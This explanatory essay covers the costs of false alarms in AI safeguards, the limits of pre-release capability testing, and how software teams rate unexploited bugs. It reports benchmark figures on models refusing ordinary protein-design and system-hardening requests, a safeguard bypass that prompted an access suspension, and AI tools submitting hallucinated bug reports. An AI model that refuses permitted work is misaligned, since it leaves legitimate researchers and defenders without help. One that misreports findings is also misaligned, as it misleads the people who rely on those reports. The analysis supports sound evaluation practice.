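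If that account is right, blocking this behaviour prevented almost no harm, while the false alarm left users without access for 19 days. Anthropic also added a filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but flags ordinary coding work more often. The account comes from the company that lost the most from the suspension, and the bypass might have been an early sign of a more serious one. Still, trying the same requests on weaker models takes little time or money, and the result could have changed the decision to suspend access.

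### What false alarms have cost

Developers acknowledge that their safeguards block legitimate work. When OpenAI announced limits on Astra's cyber abilities, it said the limits would stop some defensive work by businesses and government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to security. Several studies from 2026 measure how often safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

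*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set had closely matched wording, but one targeted an ordinary human protein and the other two had targets from more dangerous sources, such as a pathogen on a US government control list. The table shows how often some of the models refused the least and most risky versions.

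| Model | Refused, ordinary human protein | Refused, highest-risk target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of the harmless requests more than doubled, while refusals of the riskiest requests were already at 100% and couldn't rise. On this test, the change added false alarms without catching any more dangerous requests. Even some refusals in the last column may be false alarms, since those requests also described legitimate research. Both Opus models and Grok 4.20 refused 15 plainly harmful requests every time.

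The change between the two Opus versions suggests applying the rule separately to each increase in strictness. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a narrow filter avoids a net loss of 800 if the model is dangerous and causes a loss of 5 if it is harmless. Its cut-off is 0.6%. Broadening the filter avoids a further loss of 100 if the model is dangerous and causes a further loss of 45 if it is harmless, so the cut-off for that step is 31%. A developer who thinks there is a 15% chance that the model is dangerous should use the narrow filter but not broaden it.

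Results were worse on longer tasks, where nearly every combination of model and supporting software refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to produce an unnamed protein that is a toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

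The comparison puts the filters at a disadvantage, because the hazardous tasks avoid obvious warning words and many legitimate ones contain them. But real attackers would avoid those words too. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model had examined the attached data. Wintermute and colleagues found that models sometimes detected a hidden hazard when the filter did not block the task first.

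A false alarm partway through a long task can waste everything done up to that point. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of steps and any stop ends the task, only 37% of 100-step tasks will finish.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a national cybersecurity competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways to attack a computer. They also refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8%, against 11.6% for other requests). The three models dated from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The effect of stating permission is still a useful warning, because an automated defender's instructions would normally include such a statement.

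A refusal rate doesn't measure how much is lost with each refusal, though. A student whose question goes to a slightly weaker model loses very little, while a hospital under attack could lose a great deal. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with different safeguards, comes closer to measuring lost work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks. When Fable's safeguards were triggered, an older model finished the task, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

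Better filters can reduce C quickly. The purpose-built filter in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless protein requests, while a general-purpose one blocked 11.3%. In August 2026, two months after launch, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter and reported about 85% fewer interventions in its tests. The model was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development. With Fable 5.1, interventions by the cyber safeguards fell by about 60% per coding session, partly because Anthropic changed its policy to let the model look for software flaws.

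When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter mostly blocks innocent requests. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 105 innocent requests for every malicious one. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to weigh how often legitimate users make a kind of request, along with its risk and its value to defenders.

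Developers can also apply different rules to different users. OpenAI has an invitation-only programme that gives security researchers more permissive models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes recently expanded access for verified organisations in security and biomedical research, while Fable keeps its strong safeguards. Vetting lowers C because fewer legitimate users run into the filter, but small groups and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify.

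The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. In June 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that Fable's safeguards sent about 5% of queries to the older Opus model. He argued that the realistic alternative was to withhold Fable, which would have sent every query to Opus. If that is right, even a filter that caught too many harmless queries left most users better off. The argument fails if the developer could have released the model with a better filter.

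Safeguards can also harm people whose requests never trigger them. Anthropic originally planned not to tell users when it weakened Fable's answers about developing advanced AI models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an angry reaction, it made these safeguards visible within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined the filters. Visible safeguards are easier to probe, so they have to cover a wider range of requests. thezvi argued that the hidden version was still worse, because anyone who got an odd answer might suspect sabotage.

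### Objections to the rule

The rule resembles the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's form of the principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger forms forbid an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form can forbid every option, because precautions carry risks too.

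Biology filters illustrate his point. Allowing a request about growing a virus could help someone make a weapon, but blocking it could delay a vaccine, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A strong precautionary principle rules out both choices. The decision rule avoids this problem because it counts losses on both sides and can favor doing nothing. When B is very large, the rule leads to much the same choice as the precautionary principle, but whoever applies it has to show the figures behind that choice.

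A more serious objection is that anyone could justify any safeguard by imagining a bad enough disaster, because tiny probabilities of vast losses can dominate the calculation. If C is 50 and B is 50 million, the cut-off is about one in a million, and the probability that a new model is dangerous would almost always exceed it.

It is better to require a detailed case for B than to ignore probabilities below some fixed level. If a developer ignores a risk of one in 10,000 for each of 1,000 releases, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one is dangerous. A detailed case specifies the attackers, the steps they would take and the share of attackers that safeguards would stop. Because B is a net figure, the case must also subtract any disasters that the safeguards make more likely, for example by slowing vaccine research.

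This does not remove the problem entirely, because some very large values of B are defensible, and they make testing almost irrelevant. If 1% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones fail a test, a fail lowers a 10% chance of danger to about 0.2%. Lowering it to one in a million would take three such tests with completely unrelated errors, which is unrealistic when the tests share the same model, tools and testers. Evaluators in this position should say that they are basing the decision on the stakes.

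The probabilities are often guesses, as critics can point out, but a developer who refuses to estimate them still has to judge whether a model needs safeguards. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and releases it without safeguards is acting as if B were less than nine times C. Anyone who disagrees can then challenge that ratio.

Cautious guesses can do more damage than honest ones because their effects multiply. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which estimates misuse risk with a model whose inputs are highly uncertain, warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". In the worked example with B at 500, a fail means no safeguards. If an evaluator, to be safe, doubles the starting estimate to 20%, the share of dangerous models that fail to 10%, and B to 1,000, the chance of danger after a fail becomes 5.9% and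 the cut-off becomes 4.8%, so a fail now leads to safeguards. It takes all three changes to reverse the decision. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping their probabilities as accurate as possible and putting all the caution into B, where others can see it.

### Deciding with ranges

In practice, evaluators may only be able to give ranges. Suppose they put the starting chance of danger at 5–20%, expect 90–99% of dangerous models and 40–80% of harmless ones to pass the test, and put C at 20–100 and B at 500–5,000. After a pass, the chance of danger could be from 5.6% to 38%, and the cut-off from 0.4% to 17%. These ranges overlap, so the rule gives no firm answer.

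They need to find out whether B is at least 1,700. If it is, the highest possible cut-off falls just below 5.6%, and a pass justifies safeguards whatever the other numbers are, so they could stop arguing about the starting estimate. A fail is harder to act on because the chance of danger could still be as high as 11%, which would justify safeguards unless B were less than eight times C. Before clearing the model, they would need a better idea of how many dangerous models fail the test.

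If they can't narrow the ranges, they can compare the worst mistake on each side. After a pass, applying safeguards could leave them worse off by at most about 66 units on average, while skipping safeguards could cause an average loss of up to about 1,900. Choosing the smaller of these worst cases means applying safeguards. However, most of the 1,900 comes from the upper limit on B. Someone who wants safeguards could get them just by raising that limit, so it needs as much evidence as any test result.

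## Testing with limited time, money and experts

Narrowing those ranges takes more testing, but outside evaluators usually get only days or weeks with a model before its release. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed, then spot-checked the results. The table lists some of these periods, plus a more recent one from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

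| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Every period in the table is shorter. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and gave no formal assessment, because it expected the experiments to take too long to develop.

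Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that extra time reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, because testers can design tests for the particular model, repair the ones that break and run them again. But the developer has to assign staff to supervise the testers and may have to delay the release. Testing between releases reduces the risk of a delay. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent a month assessing the risk of misaligned behaviour by the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

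### When the answer comes too late

Human trials take much longer than any of these windows. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to a trial author's post for METR (2026), nobody knew whether a novice could turn that kind of help into laboratory work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the laboratory trial that followed, which CSIS also cites. It was the largest and longest of its kind, with 153 novices given eight weeks each, or up to 1,224 participant-weeks in all.

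The trial ran from June to August 2025. By the time the results came out in early 2026, Anthropic had released two new Opus models that nobody in the trial had used, so anyone rating those models had to guess how far the results applied to them.

Even a trial of this size could detect only a large effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of participants with AI (four of 77) completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% of those without it (five of 76). The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a doubling as reliably would have taken about 630 participants, four times as many.

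Evaluators can save time by keeping participants at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. A study like this can finish while its results are still useful, but it leaves out the hands-on work that a novice may find hardest.

A developer that has to decide within weeks will often apply safeguards before anyone knows whether the model needs them. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out. Anthropic says it may omit high-effort studies such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because they are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place.

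Skipping a study when the developer judges that a model doesn't advance the frontier follows the rule that a test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. This works well when the next model is only slightly better than the last and the same filter covers both. But the developer has to make that judgment without the study that might show otherwise.

The practice can also leave false alarms in place. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It applies the safeguards anyway, partly because the model is more capable than earlier models that had them. An expensive trial that cleared the model could let Anthropic loosen a filter that blocks legitimate biology work, so the decision whether to run one should take into account the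 benefit to people doing that work.

### What a small computing budget hides

Limited budgets also cause testers to miss dangers. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it has an 80% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts this at about two hours for the leading models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. No model completed AISI's simulated 20-hour network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

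These larger budgets are not very expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so testers who save that money could miss a capability that attackers could afford to use.

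Longer tasks cost more to test. AISI estimates that tasks taking a person a week need billions of tokens. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, a billion-token run could cost up to $1,200, and a thousand such runs up to $1.2 million. Each doubling of the budget also adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs more than the last.

AISI recommends reporting how the score changes with the token budget, so that others can see whether it was still rising when the test stopped. If the score had levelled off, more tokens probably won't help, although better tools still might. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model planning a biology experiment often can't check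 its plan, and evaluators need experts to judge it.

### The review of the Mythos 5.1 rating

Experts are scarce. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few specialists able to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Only three chemistry experts rated how much the model helped. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated its help at zero.

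With a panel this small, the result depends heavily on who is on it. If one specialist in five knew how to get a dangerous insight from a model, a panel of three would have a 51% chance of including nobody who did. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take a panel of 14.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of the threshold. But they thought the rating relied too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. They also criticised Anthropic for reporting no outside check of this part of the assessment, and warned that slow expert reviews may become impractical as models improve faster.

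The reviewers also questioned the model's budget on one automated test, in which it had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function and design better ones. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times more resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150–250 an hour, which gives a ratio of 6 to 15 before counting the model's processor, which narrows the gap.

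Anthropic also ran a version with two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and reports from earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The first result therefore understated what the model could do, although it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the larger budget and how much from the reports. A higher score might not have changed the rating, because the model already matched top human performers on this task and Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on weaknesses experts found in the model's judgement and ideas.

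Most participants in the expert tests used an earlier version of the model without its safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version had worse judgement than the final one, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the rating. The experts may therefore have underestimated the final model in the areas that mattered most.

### How long a crossed threshold can go unnoticed

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of how weak testing delays a warning. It puts danger on a single scale and uses four quantities:

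- y_t is how dangerous the newest AI system really is at time t.
- ŷ is the highest level of danger that tests have detected.
- y* is the threshold that evaluators want to notice.
- r(y) is test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger around level y.

If sensitivity has the same value k at every level above the threshold, the chance that tests have still missed the crossing is:

P(missed) = e^(−k(y_t − y*))

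A miss becomes less likely as AI systems move further past the threshold, because more of the tests can then detect something. If sensitivity varies, k(y_t − y*) becomes the area under the sensitivity curve r(y) between y* and y_t.

In the paper's example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and systems gain one unit per time step. The results match k = 2 for good tests and k = 0.5 for poor ones. The table also shows results for the case where evaluators have few tests for danger above level 6, which lowers sensitivity there to 0.1.

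| | Good tests | Poor tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crossing never noticed, full coverage | almost 0% | 8% |
| Average lag if noticed | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Crossing never noticed, few tests above 6 | about 10% | about 40% |
| Average lag if noticed | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |

If a step is three months, a lag of 1.5 steps is four and a half months. With poor tests, the lag seems to improve when coverage gets worse, but only because many crossings that would have been noticed late are now never noticed, and the average leaves them out. Evaluators who judge their tests by how quickly past warnings came could also mistake worse coverage for an improvement.

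Investing in tests raises their sensitivity, r(y). Doubling sensitivity at every level above the threshold squares the chance of a miss, so 40% becomes 16%. Bova and colleagues also simulate a race between developers in which spending on new tests falls over time. Tests paid for early keep the estimates accurate for a while, but systems then become too capable for those tests. The error rises sharply just past the threshold, when people may already trust the estimates.

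The paper recommends splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current estimated level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current level, their estimates fall further behind as systems improve. Testing only at a distant threshold keeps them from seeing systems approach it, so they may be unprepared when one reaches it. Starting late costs more, because evaluators have to build the same tests in less time and with less idea of what to target.

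Nobody has measured r(y) for real tests. Bova and colleagues considered evaluations by Apollo Research and METR but found their sensitivity too hard to infer, and the numbers in their example are illustrative. Their model also assumes that tests never produce false alarms, so it can't show when extra sensitivity would do more harm than good. The model is more useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget than for predicting an actual delay.

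### An order for testing

Evaluators can stretch a limited budget by running cheap tests on every model and expensive ones on only a few. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, starts with cheap benchmarks and sets the cut-offs well below expert scores, so that a dangerous model is unlikely to stay under them. A model that reaches any cut-off goes on to intensive tests of abilities that seem necessary to cause the harm in question. Testers must try as hard to draw out those abilities as an attacker who had stolen the model's weights. If they can't rule out the dangerous capability, the developer must add safeguards or halt work until it can add them.

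Those intensive tests should begin with the step that evaluators think is the bottleneck, because failure there can make the other tests unnecessary. For a novice in biology, that step may be hands-on laboratory work, while for a well-funded team it may be one that requires rare expertise.

Evaluators run a full demonstration last, and only if it could change the decision. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. A cheap screen sends on 98% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones, or about 46 in total. A bottleneck test then sends on 90% of the dangerous models it receives and 10% of the harmless ones, leaving about 12 for a full demonstration. Evaluators avoid 88 demonstrations but miss about one of the ten dangerous models, usually at the bottleneck test. They could reduce that risk by keeping some safeguards on models that the bottleneck test rules out.

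Of the 12 models left, about nine are dangerous, so safeguards are justified without a demonstration unless a false alarm would do about two and a half times as much harm as a missed danger. An unnecessary filter would rarely do that much harm, but withholding a valuable model altogether might, and a demonstration could then be worth paying for.

Developers can also drop a screen that every new model passes. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Developers can spend the time saved on the bottleneck test.

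Developers can run the screen on unfinished versions during training and save the outside testers' few days for harder work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access may be enough for testing a minor update. They would consider the deepest access, including the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further, when a model is an exceptional advance or when the decision to release it depends on the results.

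## How software security teams rate bugs nobody has exploited

When a software company's engineers find a bug that corrupts memory, they usually rate it as serious and fix it without finding out whether anyone could build an attack on it. The organisations that run the software often have more fixes than their staff can install, so many give priority to bugs that attackers are already using.

### Presuming that a bug is exploitable

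A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Some of these bugs only crash the program, while others let an attacker control what the program writes and where, and eventually run code on the victim's computer. It can take an expert weeks to work out which kind a bug is.

In 2012, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced fixes for several memory bugs that its own developers had found. It presumed that attackers could exploit at least some of them with enough effort, and rated the group Critical (Mozilla, 2012). Mozilla used almost the same wording 14 years later for Firefox 152: "we presume that with enough effort some of these could have been exploited" (reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2026-12326*).

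The presumption covers only "some of these" bugs, which makes it much easier to defend than a claim about each one. If a release fixes 30 memory bugs, and each has an independent 5% chance of being exploitable, the chance that at least one is exploitable is about 79%. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds internally. A single bug in this example still has only a 5% chance of being exploitable, so anyone who rates it as serious is deciding how to treat it and probably doesn't believe that it is exploitable.

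Chromium, the project behind Chrome, applies a similar presumption to individual bugs. Its *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* give the top rating, Critical, to memory corruption that a web page can reach in the browser's main process, which has the user's full privileges. Memory corruption in V8, the JavaScript engine, is rated High because a sandbox still contains the damage. Neither rating requires a working exploit. Chromium even treats most improper reads that its memory checker finds as writes, which are more dangerous.

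Engineers can rebut the presumption that a bug is exploitable. According to Chromium, most crashes are not vulnerabilities. For example, the browser deliberately shuts down when it runs out of memory. A crash from reading a fixed address near zero doesn't count either. Chromium's MiraclePtr defence stops attackers from exploiting many bugs in which a program uses memory after releasing it. If the memory checker marks a bug as protected by MiraclePtr, engineers reclassify it as an ordinary defect. A browser crash therefore gets a high rating only if it has a dangerous kind of cause and no known defence blocks it.

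### Why companies don't wait for proof

Proving that a bug can be exploited usually takes more work than fixing it. In 2026, XBOW, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, won a reward from Google for a full chain, an attack that starts from a web page and ends with control outside Chrome's sandbox. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that before language models, such a chain took four people six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months of expert work. Fixing a memory bug, by contrast, may only require changing a few lines of code.

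Suppose fixing a bug costs $2,000 and trying to exploit it costs $40,000. Even proof that the bug was harmless would save the company only the $2,000 fix. A failed attempt would not provide that proof, because another team might still find a way to exploit the bug.

Fixes can also arrive quickly. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced Chrome 156 on 20 October with 353 security fixes. Six of the memory bugs it rated Critical had been reported to Google between 3 and 15 October. Their fixes were therefore ready within 5 to 17 days, before an exploit team working at the old pace would have made much progress.

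Outsiders may also succeed where the company's testers failed, because they can spend longer on one bug or combine it with others. Chromium rates the individual bugs in a chain lower than the chain itself. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had produced no complete attack on Chromium, but in August 2026 XBOW's researchers used agents running on the same model to build an attack that chained three bugs, in six days. The researchers chose the targets, redirected the searches and decided which parts to join, so the result is much stronger evidence of what experts can do with Sol than of what Sol can do alone.

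### How CVSS scores a bug without an exploit

Many companies rate the severity of bugs with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. The CVSS specification, published by FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, builds the base score from properties of the bug that stay constant over time and assumes the reasonable worst-case impact. Scorers don't consider whether an exploit exists when they set the base score, because one can appear at any time.

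Version 4.0 puts exploit evidence in a separate measure, Exploit Maturity. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, from a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines its four values:

- **Attacked:** someone has reported an attack, or a toolkit that makes attacks easier exists, publicly or privately.
- **Proof-of-Concept:** exploit code is public, but there are no known attacks or toolkits.
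- **Unreported:** the available intelligence shows neither.
- **Not Defined:** the scorer has not set a value.

Not Defined is the default, used when there is no reliable intelligence. *cvss 2.2.0*, a scoring library's documentation on Docs.rs, quotes CVSS text that treats Not Defined as equivalent to Attacked "by assuming the worst case".

A Firefox bug from 2026, CVE-2026-12292, shows how much this matters. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) The bug let a malicious audio file or page make Firefox write outside the memory it had set aside. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* describes it with these values:

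- The attack runs locally, is not complex and needs no special conditions.
- The attacker needs no account on the computer, but the victim has to do something, such as open a file.
- Success causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability on the computer, and no direct loss on other systems.

CVSS 4.0 sorts each such combination into one of 270 groups. Every group has a score, and the formula then adjusts it for differences within the group. Keeping the values above fixed and changing only Exploit Maturity gives these results:

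| What the scorer knows about exploits | Exploit Maturity | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Attacks have occurred | Attacked | 8.4 | High |
| Nothing reliable | Not Defined | 8.4 | High |
| Exploit code is public, with no known attacks | Proof-of-Concept | 7.0 | High |
| No reported attacks or public exploit code | Unreported | 5.7 | Medium |

Cybersecurity Help marked the bug Unreported, which corresponds to a score of 5.7. An organisation that fixes everything scored 7 or above would fix this bug if nobody had looked for exploits, but might postpone the fix if someone had looked and found none. Looking for exploits can lower the score but never raise it above the default, so anyone who wants to treat a bug as less urgent bears the burden of proof and has a reason to look.

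The reliability of a score lowered because no exploitation is known depends on the quality of the threat intelligence, since attackers with a secret exploit have no reason to report it. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also warns that base scores measure severity, not risk, and that nobody should assess risk from them alone.

### Systems that ask for evidence of use

A software company fixes a bug once, but every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fix, check that nothing else breaks and perhaps restart machines that people depend on. Handling thousands of fixes a year is a lot of work, and most would be false alarms in the sense that nobody ever attacks the bug.

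The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, estimated in 2024 that attackers had at some point exploited about 6% of published vulnerabilities. The share they exploit at any one time is smaller. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reported evidence of about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025. That is just under 4% of the 318,000 published by June 2026.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which Empirical Security helps build, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days, according to CISOPlus' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*. Its machine-learning model uses past exploitation and other signs of threat, such as published exploit code. EPSS does not measure severity, so a bug can score 9.8 on CVSS and under 1% on EPSS.

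Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 at ranking exploited vulnerabilities above the others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing about 0.025. On the usual measure of this kind, the score for random guessing equals the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited. If Empirical Security used that measure, attackers were exploiting about 2.5% of published vulnerabilities, or roughly 8,000.

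Three figures describe how well a rule for choosing fixes works: effort, meaning how many vulnerabilities it selects; coverage, the share of all exploited vulnerabilities that it selects; and efficiency, the share of the selected ones that attackers exploit. FIRST's website compares two rules on 139,473 vulnerabilities, using exploitation seen in October 2023 and an older version of EPSS:

| Rule | Selected for fixing | Exploited ones caught | Exploited ones missed | Efficiency |
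|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVSS 7 or above | 80,024 | 3,166 (82%) | 686 | 4% |
| EPSS 10% or above | 3,735 | 2,435 (63%) | 1,417 | 65% |

The CVSS rule catches 731 more exploited vulnerabilities but selects 76,289 more vulnerabilities in total, or about 103 unnecessary fixes for each additional exploited vulnerability. The broader rule therefore makes sense only if missing an exploited vulnerability is worse than making about 103 unnecessary fixes. A bank might accept that trade-off for a server exposed to the internet but not for a printer.

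*Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) had already reported similar efficiency figures, with attackers exploiting only about 5–7% of the vulnerabilities scored 7 or above. Security teams worked for years with a rule that was wrong more than nine times out of ten because each mistake did fairly little harm.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets a much stricter standard of proof. It adds a bug to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities only if there is reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear fix, so false alarms should be rare. A 2021 directive gave federal civilian agencies deadlines for fixing the bugs listed there. But the catalogue had only about 1,500 entries at the end of 2025. Even if attackers had used all of them in a single month, they would have been only an eighth of the 12,000 that Empirical Security counted.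 CISA and Empirical Security collect different evidence, so the comparison is rough, but an organisation that fixed only what CISA lists would miss many exploited bugs.

CERT/CC criticised CVSS and then, in 2019, published Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree to combine evidence of exploitation with the possible consequences. In CISA's version, the decision depends on whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and the public.

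The Firefox bug can go through this tree too. Suppose attackers can't automate the attack because each victim has to open something, success gives them total control, and the computers matter a great deal. With no known exploit, the rating is "Track*", or fix the bug on the normal schedule and watch for changes. Public exploit code raises it to "Attend", or fix it sooner than usual. Active attacks raise it to "Act", or fix it as soon as possible. A bug can't be rated "Act" without active attacks, whatever the other three answers are.

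All these systems have a drawback that their efficiency figures don't include. CISA adds a vulnerability to its catalogue only after somebody has attacked it. Waiting for that evidence is tolerable when the first victims are a few companies that can recover, and everyone else then has time to install the fix. The method would be useless if the first attack could do most of the damage.

### Rating on presumption, paying for proof

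Chrome's developers rate the severity of memory corruption by where it occurs and how an attacker could reach it, so a serious bug needs fixing even if nobody has shown an exploit. The severity sets the schedule. Chromium aims to get fixes to all users within 30 days for Critical bugs and 60 days for High ones. If there is evidence of a weaponised exploit or active attacks, the target becomes seven days or less, whatever the severity.

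Google applies the same distinction to the rewards it pays outside researchers. A March 2025 version of the *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $25,000 for evidence of memory corruption in the most sensitive parts of the browser, up to $90,000 for showing control over what the program wrote and where, and up to $250,000 for demonstrating that an attacker could run code.

AI tools then made bugs much easier to find, and Google changed the prices. In spring 2026, as SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported, the base reward for a memory-safety bug fell to $500, with higher payments for bugs that attackers could more easily reach or exploit. A full chain was still worth up to $250,000. The cut seems to have gone too far, because Google raised the base to $2,000 in October. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, lists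 the other new terms:

- $4,000 for a controlled read or a crash in the browser, graphics or network process
- up to $20,000 for a controlled write
- up to $8,000 for a write, or a use of released memory, in the process that displays web pages
- a flat $5,000 for problems with V8's sandbox

The severity of memory corruption doesn't depend on these prices. A reward reflects how much Google needs outside help to learn something. Once AI could find ordinary memory bugs in bulk, another report of one was worth less to Google, even though the bug still had to be fixed. A working exploit chain is still valuable because it shows how an attacker gets past several defences at once.

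Google also pays people to test its assumptions of safety. It no longer counts bugs covered by its MiraclePtr defence as security issues, which would be a serious mistake if attackers could get around MiraclePtr. SecurityWeek reports that Google offers a $250,000 bonus for showing how to do so, the same as for a full exploit chain.

The presumption covers only the step from a bug to an exploit. Researchers still have to show that the bug exists, and in the spring Google began asking for "concrete proof", meaning a test case that reproduces the bug. In October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software, after a surge of automated submissions. Google judged many of them invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). It had warned in March about reports of bugs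 that AI tools had hallucinated. If a team had to presume that every claimed bug was real, checking the claims would take time away from fixing real bugs.

### SHA-1: twelve years from theory to demonstration

Cryptographers often abandon an algorithm long before anyone has broken it in practice. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures depended on it because a signature covers the fingerprint, not the whole file. An attacker who could create a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, could get a harmless document signed and attach the signature to a harmful one.

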